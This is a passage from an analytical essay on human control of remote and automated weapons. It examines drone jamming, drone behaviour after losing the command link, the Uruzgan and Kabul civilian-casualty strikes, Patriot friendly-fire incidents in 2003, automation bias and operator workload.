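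These figures exclude missions that the team declined because of weather, faults or interference. Including them lowers the success rate to between 20 and 30 percent, so jamming probably prevented more attacks than the 31 percent suggests. Jajcay was arguing that NATO armies should not buy FPV drones, so he had some reason to emphasize failures, and his figures cover only one team in a heavily contested sector. But he was not promoting a jamming unit, and he based his figures on a count of sorties.

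Units that operate jammers give higher numbers. *95% of enemy drones neutralized by EW systems* (2025), an announcement by Ukraine's 7th Air Assault Corps marking a day in honour of electronic warfare specialists, puts the corps' success rate at "up to 95%". EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones 'Fall Prey' To Russian EW Attacks* cites a Russian counter-drone unit, which told the newspaper Izvestia that 90 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets around Bakhmut. That figure includes drones that failed because of distance and terrain. Both units have an interest in reporting a high figure, and the corps' "up to 95%" could describe a single good day.

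Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian unit downs 696 Russian drones in 19 days* gives a more specific count from the jamming operators of Ukraine's 413th Regiment, who said they had suppressed 646 FPV drones and 50 larger Molniya drones. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of drones that got through.

Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones "lost" due to EW increased to 45%* concerns attacks with Shahed-type drones, long-range weapons that mostly fly to coordinates set before launch. Most have no operator, so jamming usually makes them lose track of their position rather than lose contact with a person.

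Jajcay's figure of 31 percent is the best available evidence of how jamming affected cheap analogue drones in 2024 and 2025, but it may be too high for newer ones. Schwennesen found in January 2026 that Ukrainian radios that detect jamming and switch channels had proved remarkably resistant to it, though video was still the weak point.

### What a machine does without its operator

A machine in the lost-link state no longer receives its operator's commands. Whoever sets a drone's response in advance must also decide how long the link must be lost before the drone reacts. If the wait is too short, a momentary dropout interrupts an ordinary flight, but if it is too long, the drone flies on with nobody in control.

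The simplest response to a lost link is to hold position or circle until it returns. This suits a brief interruption, but it uses fuel and may keep the drone inside the jammed area. Flying back to a chosen point takes the drone away from the jammer, provided it can still determine its position. The route may cross a mountain, other air traffic or a border, and in a war it can lead the enemy to the crew. Landing at once is sensible over an empty field, but it would be dangerous if the drone were above a motorway. A drone can also destroy itself to avoid capture, but the debris falls on anyone below.

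An attack drone that loses its link may continue its attack. Horowitz and colleagues describe Ukraine's TFL-1, a guidance system that carries on by itself if the link fails after a human has chosen the target. *When The Russians Jam, Ukraine's Best Strike Drones Navigate By Themselves* (Axe, 2026) explains that larger Ukrainian strike drones can keep navigating by comparing the ground below with stored images. Continuing lets a drone attack despite the jamming, but the operator can no longer cancel the attack. US policy limits which targets a weapon may attack after losing its link.

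The right response depends on where the drone is when the link fails, which the people choosing the response cannot know in advance. Manufacturers build in some procedures, and crews fill in the details. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* explains that when a Reaper's generator fails, its crew can use the remaining battery power to set a new emergency mission, which brings the aircraft back after the satellite link fails.

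An Abbreviated Accident Investigation Board found that another crew, whose Reaper had a failed generator, programmed a route to an emergency landing crew and then switched off the satellite link. The second crew made contact and took control, but by then the battery was too weak for a safe landing, and supervisors ordered the crew to ditch the aircraft in the mountains. The programmed route had at least brought the Reaper within reach of people who could choose where it came down.

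Lost-link plans can fail. On 21 August 2017 a Predator flying from Turkey's Incirlik Air Base lost its satellite link and crashed in the country's southeast without attempting its preprogrammed emergency mission, according to Air Force Times' *That second Predator crash in four days back in 2017* (2019). Two weeks later another Predator lost its link and disappeared. An Abbreviated Accident Investigation Board could not establish why the crew had failed to regain contact, and searchers had not found the wreckage when the investigation ended.

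In September 2020, an American crew accidentally cut the link to another unit's Reaper as it rolled along a runway in Kuwait after landing. The crew was trying to launch a second Reaper on the same frequency. The first aircraft lost its uplink and began an uncontrolled left turn. Its lost-link procedure took over the engine, and the aircraft left the runway and suffered catastrophic damage, Air Combat Command reported. The first Reaper's crew was close enough to use a line-of-sight link, but that did not help once another nearby transmitter was using the same frequency.

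### The Reaper that would not turn back

On 13 September 2009 an armed Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan stopped responding to its crew. It kept flying toward the edge of Afghan airspace until a crewed US aircraft brought it down in a remote part of the north, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*. The Air Force had no reports of injuries or damage to civilian property.

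Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* adds details from a New York Times report on leaked Pentagon documents. Controllers in the United States tried repeatedly to regain contact as the Reaper headed for Tajikistan. Commanders then sent an F-15E fighter from Bagram Airfield, whose missile knocked out the drone's engine. At the last minute, the remote crew regained control and deliberately steered the Reaper into a mountainside.

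A spokesman quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* said the order to shoot down the drone came only after the Air Force had exhausted all options for regaining control. The magazine called it the first time a pilot had to shoot down an errant drone. Drone Wars' *Drone Crash Database* lists a later case, in which Ukraine shot down its own Bayraktar TB2, a large armed drone, over Kyiv on 4 May 2023 after its operators lost control.

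The Afghan case is good evidence for keeping a second way to stop a machine without using its normal link, but weaker evidence for putting the operator nearby. The fighter had to come from another airfield, and it succeeded because it had time to catch the Reaper before the border. There would be no time to intercept a small drone seconds from its target.

### Moving the transmitter forward

The most direct way to strengthen a command link is to send the operator closer to the front. Jajcay's pilots worked up to 10 kilometres from their drones, well within range of enemy weapons. Molloy calls the drone operator "Target #1", and *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike*, a study from the Royal United Services Institute in London, reports that Russia's Rubicon drone unit hunts Ukrainian operators. An operator who moves forward to keep control of a drone may therefore be killed and lose control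 of it.

Being near the transmitter is especially dangerous because the enemy can use its signal to locate it. Molloy advises separating the ground station and antennas from both the operator and the commander. The distance in the jamming formula is measured from the drone to the transmitting antenna, so the operator can sit somewhere else, connected by a cable or another radio link, without weakening the signal that reaches the drone.

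A relay takes this separation further by receiving the operator's commands and retransmitting them from closer to the drone, often from a second drone hovering high enough to clear hills and buildings. In the earlier example, a 1-watt relay one kilometre from the drone would reduce the jammer's advantage from 30 dB to 10 dB, while the operator stayed 10 kilometres back. But the relay also needs a clear signal from the operator, and if the enemy jams it or shoots it down, every drone that depends on it loses contact. Schwennesen notes that analogue video relays extend range but somewhat reduce picture quality.

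More elaborate versions are now in use. Since late 2025, Russian forces have been developing mesh networks, in which drones pass on one another's signals, and upgrading "mothership" drones, which carry a smaller attack drone most of the way, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*. Each added drone extends the operator's reach, but the enemy can also find it.

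### Replacing radio with a cable

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable behind it as it flies. Commands and video travel through the cable as light, so a jammer has no radio receiver to attack. Molloy dates the first documented use in Ukraine to 7 March 2024, when the Ukrainian radio expert Serhiy Beskrestnov identified Russian drones flying this way. Ukrainian forces followed a week later. A Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that his company had built one in 2022, but that 500 metres of cable then cost $1,000.

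The cable is most useful in the final seconds before impact. It keeps the picture clear as the drone descends behind a building, down a staircase or into a basement, where a radio signal would be lost. Pilots also land these drones beside roads and wait for a vehicle. In both cases the pilot can choose the target and change their mind almost until the drone hits. The cable adds negligible delay, since light crosses 50 kilometres of glass in about a quarter of a millisecond.

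In January 2026 these drones typically had a range of 15 to 25 kilometres. Molloy cites later reports of 40 to 50 kilometres, and of Russian efforts to reach 65. A longer cable needs a heavier spool, so the drone can carry less explosive and is less agile. Jajcay adds that pilots cannot easily circle a target or double back without tangling the cable, and that several operators he spoke to resisted using these drones. In the woods of Russia's Kursk region, attackers had to fly slowly to avoid snagging the cable, and soldiers shot the drones down with shotguns. If the cable breaks, the operator is cut off from the drone, as with jamming.

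Price has become another limit. A 50-kilometre spool rose from around $300 to about $2,500 by May 2026, according to the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia*. The new price is seven times that of a cheap radio-controlled FPV drone. Both sides import most of their cable from China, but Russia relies on it more heavily, so the increase has hurt Russian units more.

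### Borrowing somebody else's network

Low-orbit satellites offer much greater range. Rob Lee, a specialist on the Russian military, told the Kyiv Independent that SpaceX's Starlink service is "almost impossible to jam". One reason is that its terminals point narrow beams at the sky and pick up relatively little from a jammer on the ground. An operator can then see and steer the drone from far behind the front.

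Users of such a link depend on the company that runs it. On 1 February 2026 SpaceX blocked Russian users' Starlink access in Ukraine. As with successful jamming, Russian operators could no longer direct their drones through the satellites, however good their equipment was. The Institute for the Study of War judged that the block was already weakening Russia's ability to hit Ukrainian supply lines at longer ranges. No Russian jamming of Starlink had had a comparable effect on Ukraine.

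Operators can also keep the link through mobile phone networks. Molloy reports that a growing number of drones carry SIM cards for Ukrainian networks, which let operators steer them or correct their targets over the mobile internet. Ukraine's security service used Russian networks in Operation Spiderweb on 1 June 2025. It hid small drones in lorries, which drivers took close to Russian air bases, and launched them from there. Schwennesen gives the attack's reach as 4,000 kilometres, but the drones flew only the last short stretch.

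The pilots in the Spiderweb attack could be thousands of kilometres from their drones because a phone mast near the air base sent the final signal. The method depended on surprise, since a government that expects such an attack can switch the network off. Russia has since repeatedly restricted mobile internet use. The Kyiv Independent found that the restrictions inconvenienced ordinary Russians but had no apparent effect on Ukrainian strikes, probably because many long-range drones can find their targets without a mobile connection.

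By 2026 Ukraine was also using remote control to defend its own territory. In the first confirmed interception of this kind, on the night of 24 March, remotely operated interceptor drones destroyed Shaheds during a large Russian attack. In April the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a wider rollout that would let pilots work from Kyiv, Lviv or abroad, hundreds or even thousands of kilometres from the target. Molloy notes that pilots can track a target visually and adapt as it moves. The interceptors have limited range, so they still have to launch near the Shaheds' route.

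### Directing drones from a crewed aircraft

A crewed aircraft carries both the transmitter and the operator forward. Crews of US Army Apache helicopters can direct Gray Eagle drones, and the US Air Force has been developing "collaborative combat aircraft", uncrewed jets that fighter pilots would direct in flight. Over short distances, even a modest radio can withstand a powerful jammer. In open space, the signal from a 10-watt transmitter 10 kilometres from a drone is as strong when it reaches the drone as the signal from a 1,000-watt jammer 100 kilometres away. If the same transmitter were 200 kilometres from the drone, the jammer's signal there would be 400 times stronger than the transmitter's.

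The arrangement puts the crew back within reach of enemy missiles, which remote operation was partly meant to avoid. The pilot also has to direct the drone while flying their own aircraft. The fighter pilots in Thirtyacre's study had trouble returning their attention to the opponent when delay made a single aircraft harder to fly, and a pilot under attack may have little attention left for the drone's target. That pilot will probably have to give the drone broad instructions and leave more of the flying to its software.

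Being nearby is also of limited use without a command link. The F-15E crew in 2009 was far closer to the runaway Reaper than the controllers in the United States were, but the crew could not turn the drone around and could only shoot at it.

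## What a remote operator can and cannot see

Even when the link survives delay and jamming, a remote operator receives only what the machine's sensors collect and the link has the bandwidth to carry. The operator must then interpret it correctly. In Afghanistan, remote crews with working links and hours of video twice mistook civilians for attackers and helped to kill them.

### Three levels of awareness

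Mica Endsley, an engineer who later became chief scientist of the US Air Force, described three levels of situational awareness: perceiving, understanding and anticipating. A drone operator might perceive three vehicles and thirty people, understand them to be fighters or families, and expect them to attack or drive on. An error in perception carries through to the other two levels. Understanding also affects perception, so an operator who already believes that the vehicles hold fighters will more readily see a rifle in a blurred shape.

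The wider the camera's view, the less detail the operator can see. Suppose a drone films people six kilometres away with a picture 640 pixels wide. At a viewing angle of one degree, the picture covers about 105 metres and each pixel covers 16 centimetres. A rifle is then five or six pixels long and less than one pixel thick, and a ten-year-old is only about two pixels shorter than an adult. At four degrees, the picture covers about 420 metres, but the rifle is little more than one pixel long.

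Compression removes more detail. Uncompressed black-and-white video of 640 by 480 pixels, at 30 frames a second, needs about 74 million bits per second. A link that carries 3 million bits per second can transmit this video only if software compresses it to about 1/25 of its size, partly by discarding small variations in the image, which may include the rifle.

| Limit | Perceiving | Understanding | Anticipating |
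|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow view | People and roads outside the frame are missing | The operator cannot compare the target with its surroundings | Someone walking into the frame comes as a surprise |
| No sound or motion | Voices, engine noise and vibration are missing | A quarrel or a failing engine is harder to recognise | There is less warning of a fight or a stall |
| Compression | Small shapes blur or vanish | A child may look like an adult, or a tool like a rifle | Slight changes of speed or direction show up late |
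| Shift change | The new crew missed the earlier events | It may inherit conclusions without the evidence | It looks for whatever the old crew expected |

More sensory cues do not always help a remote pilot. In *Remotely Piloted Aircraft*, a University of New South Wales study, 18 pilots completed six navigation and twelve spotting tasks with a drone. They flew by watching the drone directly, using a monitor that showed its camera view, or wearing goggles, with and without sound and wind. Pilots were quicker and strayed less horizontally with the monitor. Sound improved some results and worsened others. The researchers suggest that sound helps when the picture lacks detail but becomes noise when the picture is good enough.

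The sample was small, but the monitor result suggests that there is more than one kind of closeness. A pilot watching a drone from the ground has to judge its position from a distance, while the camera shows the view from the drone itself. Still, it is much easier to score how well someone keeps to a course than how well they judge a stranger's intentions.

### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

At 3 a.m. a US Special Forces team landed with 30 Afghan soldiers and police near Khod, a village in Uruzgan province, to look for a bomb factory. The Taliban called fighters to gather for an attack in radio messages that were intercepted, and the crew aboard an AC-130 gunship spotted vehicles a few miles to the north, driving towards the village. When the gunship ran low on fuel, a Predator crew at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada took over watching the vehicles.

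The ground force commander would decide whether to attack, but he could not see the vehicles. Information about them passed through several people. A pilot, a sensor operator and an intelligence coordinator watched the video in Nevada. Image analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the same video and sent the crew typed messages. The pilot reported by radio to an air controller in Khod, who worked beside the commander.

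In *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, published in Geographical Imaginations, the geographer Derek Gregory reconstructed the morning from Major General Timothy McHale's official inquiry. At 5:36 the screeners reported at least one child beside a vehicle, and two minutes later they reported two. The sensor operator doubted that children would be out at that hour. The pilot complained that the screeners were quicker to report children than rifles, and told the controller about two "possible children". When an intelligence sergeant later read the screeners' messages to the inquiry, they did not contain the word "possible".

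At 5:40 the screeners saw a man help a child into a vehicle. The crew, possibly watching the same event, saw somebody thrown into the back of a truck. The pilot reported the "potential use of human shields" without consulting the screeners. When the travellers stopped to pray at dawn, the crew took this as a sign they were Taliban. The sensor operator decided a warm spot in the infrared image was a pile of guns. When people got out without rifles, the crew assumed they had left the rifles in the vehicles.

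Just before 7 a.m., two F-15E jets flew over, although the commander had asked for helicopters, and the vehicles turned west, away from Khod. The chief screener wrote that the vehicles seemed to be leaving the area, then that they were too far from the troops to be flanking them. The crew never passed this on. The pilot later called flanking "the most conservative call" because assuming an attack kept the troops safe. But one of McHale's investigators, a former brigade commander, thought a conservative call was one that led him to hold fire.

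The screeners were sometimes wrong too. They also reported possible weapons, and they later counted 21 men, no women and two possible children. The crew estimated that the children were in their early teens, and the screeners agreed, then reduced the count to one adolescent. The controller replied that a twelve- or thirteen-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

At the Special Forces headquarters in Kandahar, an officer coming on shift needed 15 to 20 minutes to catch up. The outgoing officer told him that the vehicles were probably answering a call to attack. He accepted this, but he also saw that they were driving away, and he fetched a military lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan. Cowan asked how far the vehicles were from the troops, and a sergeant measured 12.8 kilometres. Cowan found no sign of hostile action or intent. He reasoned that because the picture was so poor, anyone the screeners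 could recognise as a child must be quite young.

The headquarters agreed to send Apache helicopters to stop and search the vehicles, but nobody told the ground commander. He had heard new radio intercepts, believed that fighters were surrounding his force and cleared two other helicopters to attack. They fired at 8:46, according to Holder's (2021) study of the official transcripts, *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*. The crews stopped when they noticed brightly coloured clothing, which suggested women and children, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). Observers reported women within six minutes and children within 25. The travellers were unarmed, and the attack killed up to 23 people and injured 12.

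They were Hazaras, members of an ethnic group that the Taliban had persecuted, travelling together in the dark for safety. One woman later said both men and women had got out at the prayer stop. A person at the roadside would have seen the women, whom neither the crew nor the screeners recognised on the video. A search would have found no weapons.

Being in the same district helped much less. The commander was about 11 kilometres away according to the Los Angeles Times, though other estimates are as high as 21. He could hear threats on the radio but could not see the people supposedly making them. The Afghan troops beside him reinforced the error by saying that anyone driving down from that area at night with lights on was coming to fight.

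McHale concluded that the Predator crew "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was not an attacking force. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) also blames the command posts, which did not give the commander the evidence that the vehicles posed no threat. The commander waited several hours before attacking, but he received little accurate information in that time.

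### Kabul, 29 August 2021

Three days before this strike, a bomb at Kabul airport killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghans during the American evacuation. US forces then received more than 60 reports of further threats in 36 hours, some of them contradictory. According to several, ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, would use a white Toyota Corolla. General Kenneth McKenzie set out this timeline in a briefing by CENTCOM, the US command responsible for the region (*General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command*, 2021).

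Up to six Reaper drones were watching a compound that analysts linked to ISIS-K. At 8:52 a.m. a white Corolla arrived, and one of the people inside collected a bag. A strike cell at a base in Qatar, the team that directed such attacks, followed the car, according to Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*.

At 9:35 a.m. the car reached an aid organisation's office, where the men later unloaded bags and jugs. At about that time the team received a report that an ISIS-K leader was dropping off supplies, which seemed to match the video. In the afternoon several men loaded the car with objects that the team took for explosives. At 4:51 p.m. the car backed into a yard three kilometres from the airport, and two minutes later a missile hit it.

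The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for the aid organisation, and the New York Times later reported that he had been carrying containers of water. The strike killed him and nine others, seven of them children. The team also mistook the large fireball for a second explosion, which would have meant a bomb in the car, but CENTCOM later found that the most likely cause was a propane tank.

CBS News, citing the Air Force inspector general's findings, reported that a child was visible on the video two minutes before launch and that nobody noticed in real time. Two minutes is far longer than the delay on a satellite link, so faster signals would not have helped. The team believed that only two men were in the yard, one of them inside the car.

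McKenzie said that this was "not a rushed strike", but he also said that "extreme time pressure" had prevented a longer study of the target. Both statements can be true, because eight hours is a long time to watch a car but too short to learn that its driver picks up colleagues and carries water on an ordinary working day.

A colleague in the office car park could have identified the jugs, and a neighbour could have said that children lived in the house. American troops were at the airport, but a soldier sent to search the car might have died if it had held a bomb. American leaders there also thought the car was a threat. They were thousands of kilometres closer to it than a crew in Nevada would have been, but they had no better evidence of what was in it.

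The inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had taken part directly. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) summarises his conclusion that the deaths resulted from execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits an existing belief. He found no violation of law, and recommended procedures to reduce that bias and a review of how crews check for civilians.

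Said cautioned reporters against drawing wider conclusions from a "very unique" strike. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* questions whether the problem was so limited, and the Uruzgan strike supports that doubt. In both cases somebody decided early that a vehicle was hostile, then treated ordinary behaviour, such as praying or loading a car, as further evidence.

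### What remote crews do better

A pilot in a fast jet may have only seconds to look at a target. A Reaper can circle for hours with a larger camera, and people elsewhere can study the same video. Duray (2019), in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations*, gives the example of an attack by four Reapers on a training camp in a canyon with a floor 15 feet wide. Fast aircraft would have lost sight of the target behind the cliffs. Duray was an Air Force officer arguing for wider use of Reapers, and he does not name the place or date, but flying slowly would plausibly help in such terrain.

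His account also shows that remote crews benefit from being close to each other. Three of the four crews worked in the same location. Two of those, which could talk over an intercom and share data, made three further attacks in under seven minutes. The fourth crew, at another location, had to wait two hours for its first coordinated attack.

Duray warns against leaving decisions to someone "watching a delayed feed from an operations center". Uruzgan provides evidence for and against this view. Colonel Gus Benton, a senior Special Forces commander at Bagram Airfield, watched the Predator video without looking at a map, wrongly concluded that the vehicles were still approaching Khod and pressed Kandahar for a strike. Cowan watched the same video from Kandahar, asked for the distance and reached a better conclusion, but this did not help a commander who never heard it. Sharing the video allows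 more people to correct errors or introduce new ones.

Remote crews are also not in danger, so they don't need to shoot first to save their own lives. In Uruzgan, though, the crew felt responsible for troops who seemed to be in danger, which created much of the same urgency. Whether distance makes people more willing to use force is a separate question.

Crews on board aircraft make similar mistakes. In June 2014 an aircrew over southern Afghanistan saw muzzle flashes and asked controllers on the ground in the area whether there were infrared strobes, which would have marked friendly troops. The controllers said no. They did not realise that the aircraft's targeting equipment could not detect the strobes, as FEDweek's *Poor communication execution led to friendly fire incident* explains. The aircrew did not know this either. The aircraft's bombs killed five American soldiers and an Afghan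 sergeant. The official inquiry is CENTCOM's *Investigation Report of the Fixed Wing Close Air Support Airstrike* (2014).

Near Kunduz in September 2009, crewed F-15Es bombed people who had gathered around two stolen fuel trucks. German troops had ordered the strike. *Seeing and Unmaking Civilians in Afghanistan* (Wilke, 2017) gives estimates of the dead ranging from 50 to 179. In Kunduz in 2015, an AC-130 killed 42 patients and medical workers at a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital. ZNetwork's *Pentagon Special Ops Killing of Pregnant Afghan Women Was Appropriate Use* compares that attack with a night raid near Gardez on 12 February 2010, nine days before the Uruzgan strike. In the raid, American soldiers on the ground killed members of an Afghan family, including pregnant women.

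These cases show that being present does not guarantee correct identification, but they cannot show whether remote or onboard crews misidentify people more often. Remote aircraft released only 255 of the 4,163 bombs and missiles that coalition aircraft used in Afghanistan in 2009, or 6.1 percent, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*. A fair comparison would have to account for that difference and also count strikes that remote crews guided without firing, as in Uruzgan, where crewed helicopters fired the missiles.

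The Uruzgan strike failed mainly because of misinterpretation, and distance made the error harder to correct. The women were not visible in the video, but people in Florida and Kandahar could see enough to doubt the attack, and stopping the vehicles was a practical alternative. In Kabul, distance mattered more. Closer attention to the video might have revealed the child and delayed the launch, but nobody could have told from above whether a jug held water or explosives. The team wrongly acted as if the rest of the day's video had shown what was inside.

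### The accident record

The UNSW study links remote crews' weaker sensory cues to higher accident rates than those of crewed aircraft. In 2012 Bloomberg calculated 9.31 accidents per 100,000 flight hours for the US Air Force's Predators, Reapers and Global Hawks together, compared with 3.03 for the whole fleet. The gap had narrowed by 2014, when The Washington Post reported that the rate of serious accidents over the previous five years was about 4.8 for Predators and 3.2 for Reapers, compared with about 1.5 to 2 for F-15 and F-16 fighters.

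Accident rates per hour make drones look safer than rates per flight do, because a drone spends much longer in steady flight between take-off and landing. If a Reaper flight lasts 20 hours and a fighter flight lasts two, then 100,000 hours contain 5,000 Reaper flights or 50,000 fighter flights. At 3.2 accidents per 100,000 hours for the Reaper and 2 for the fighter, that makes about 6.4 accidents per 10,000 flights for the Reaper and 0.4 for the fighter. But some of the difference is due to drones being cheaper aircraft with fewer backup systems, rather than to the pilot's location.

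In *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (2004), Kevin Williams of the Federal Aviation Administration sorted accidents in US Army, Navy and Air Force records by cause. Human factors played a part in 21 to 68 percent of accidents, depending on the type of aircraft. For most types, mechanical or electrical failure was a more common cause than human error. His human-factors category included errors of skill and procedure as well as alarms and display design, so poor displays and awareness account for a smaller share of accidents than those percentages suggest.

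All these figures predate automatic landing on Air Force Reapers, and the Air Force retired the Predator in 2018. They are good evidence that early remote aircraft crashed more often, but weak evidence about how a current Reaper compares with a fighter.

### One person, many machines

It is harder for one person to stay aware when watching several machines. The officer on night duty in Kandahar usually monitored eight to ten operations at once. He had been in the post for three weeks. During the Uruzgan mission he made no log entry for about two hours after 5:36, although the Predator video was playing on a giant screen in front of him.

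Supervising drones from a single control station creates the same difficulty. Suppose that each drone asks for a human decision every ten minutes on average, and that each decision takes an average of one minute. The share of time that the supervisor is busy is

*ρ* = *N* × *s* / *T*

where *N* is the number of drones, *s* is the time per decision and *T* is the average time between one drone's requests. If requests arrive at random and some decisions take longer than others, a standard queueing model gives

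average wait = *s* × *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*)

The wait comes before the human looks at the request, so it adds to *H* in the time test. The last column below shows how often the supervisor would miss a three-minute deadline.

| Drones | Supervisor busy | Attention available per drone each hour | Average wait | Decisions later than three minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 20 min | 26 s | 12% |
| 5 | 50% | 12 min | 1 min | 22% |
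| 7 | 70% | 8.6 min | 2 min 20 s | 41% |
| 9 | 90% | 6.7 min | 9 min | 74% |

Going from seven drones to nine increases the operator's work by less than a third but nearly quadruples the time a drone waits for help. A simpler estimate, which engineers call fan-out, divides the time a machine can manage alone by the time it needs from a human, then adds one. Here that gives 9/1 + 1, or ten drones, which one operator can handle only if their requests don't overlap. Real requests often do, for instance when a group of drones meets the same jammer.

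Cummings and Guerlain (2007) measured such a limit in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*. They had 42 US Navy personnel redirect simulated missiles in flight, with each person controlling 8, 12 or 16. Performance and situational awareness fell significantly at 16. The results suggested that performance declines markedly once an operator is busy more than 70 percent of the time, which corresponds to seven drones in the example. The number of machines one person can control depends on the task, since sixteen missiles that need little input may take less attention than two drones each searching a crowded street.

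Software can shorten the wait for urgent requests by putting them first. But it must identify which requests are urgent, often from the same limited sensor data that the human was supposed to check. If it does not detect a child in the image, it may leave that request at the back of the queue until after the missile has hit.

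## Crews beside the weapon who still lost control

Being beside a weapon is not enough to secure human authority over it. Air-defence crews work at the weapon's own consoles, and their commands travel only a short distance to the launcher, so satellite delay cannot slow them and an enemy can do little to jam them. Yet Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and in December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a jet from the aircraft carrier it was protecting and narrowly missed another.

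### Patriot's two modes

Two soldiers in a van called the engagement control station operate a Patriot battery's weapons. Software labels each radar track on their displays as, for example, an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters. It also ranks the threats and, in semi-automatic mode, waits for approval before firing. In automatic mode, it fires unless stopped. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes switching to automatic as trading control to the computer.

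An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the logic of its automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Friendly aircraft do not fly there, and a mistaken launch would have been a minor concern in a nuclear war, but Patriot operates in the crowded airspace below. Hawley calls Patriot's software "brittle", meaning it handles unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably.

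When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for crews to manage each step of an interception, so they switched to automatic. The Army was very pleased with the results, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley warned about this way of using the system in a 1992 paper. The Army later shortened training and put less experienced soldiers at the consoles.

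### The Tornado and the F/A-18

In March 2003 a Patriot system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the crew had less than ten seconds to decide whether to fire. If the classification had been correct, the missile might have been heading for the battery's own radar, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. The Patriot missile destroyed the Tornado and killed both men on board.

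It is not clear which mode the Patriot battery was using when it shot down the Tornado. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a human confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified track. If the Tornado shootdown was one of these, the crew had the stronger form of control and still approved the mistaken attack.

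Commanders now wanted a second look before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could select a target but not fire at it. Only the launcher setting prevented an automatic launch.

A few days later, in early April, radar interference produced a track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who coordinated several batteries from the battalion's command post, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare for a possible launch, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Near the expected target, the Patriot missile switched on its seeker to look for the nonexistent ballistic missile, but found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot.

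Hawley writes that the director either did not know the batteries' mode or forgot it under pressure. Either way, the director could not veto a launch without knowing it was about to happen. The director was also in a different command post from the crews who carried out the order. Both had direct access to controls, but neither fully knew what those controls would do.

US Patriot units fired on 11 targets during the invasion. Nine were ballistic missiles, all successfully engaged, and two were friendly aircraft, so 18 percent of the targets were friendly. Treating the 11 engagements as a random sample gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 52 percent, which is wide because there were so few engagements. The danger to a friendly aircraft passing a battery was far lower than 18 percent, since most flights never became targets.

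An Army board of inquiry recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director for not terminating the engagement. The board held that enough evidence was available after the launch to justify aborting the missile. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted and called the board's reasoning obvious hindsight bias. He argued that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and he has never believed that they knew for certain they had engaged an aircraft.

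Hawley's 1992 warning gives him some reason to blame the organisation rather than the director, and the board's reports are classified, so outsiders cannot check how clear the evidence was. His case for blaming the organisation is stronger for the order than for the failure to abort. The same words meant "prepare" or "fire" depending on a mode setting elsewhere, and punishing the person who gave the order would not have stopped the next person from making the same mistake.

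### Why a crew accepts a wrong track

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Psychologists had known since the 1940s that this is hard. Norman Mackworth, working for Britain's Royal Air Force, had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps and respond when it occasionally jumped twice as far as usual. They missed about 15 percent of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. Mackworth's observers at least knew exactly what to look for, whereas a Patriot operator has to notice that a track which looks like a missile may be something else.

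The operators needed to be willing to disagree with the machine as well as pay attention. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's wrong advice.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how people respond when a computer aid misses an event or gives wrong advice. Students performed a simulated flying task, some with a computer that alerted them to events and recommended actions. The experimenters told them that the computer was not perfect but that the gauges were always accurate. When the computer missed an event, the students using it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent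 for students who had only the gauges. When the computer gave wrong advice, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

These were students with nothing at stake, so the percentages do not carry over to soldiers. But the students had a second source of information that they knew to be correct, which gave them an advantage over a Patriot crew.

The Army's training encouraged automation bias. According to Hawley, operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but operator training never covered this. The board of inquiry criticised "rote drills", and Patriot's culture emphasised "trusting the system without question". Crews became quick at standard procedures but had little practice deciding when the system was wrong.

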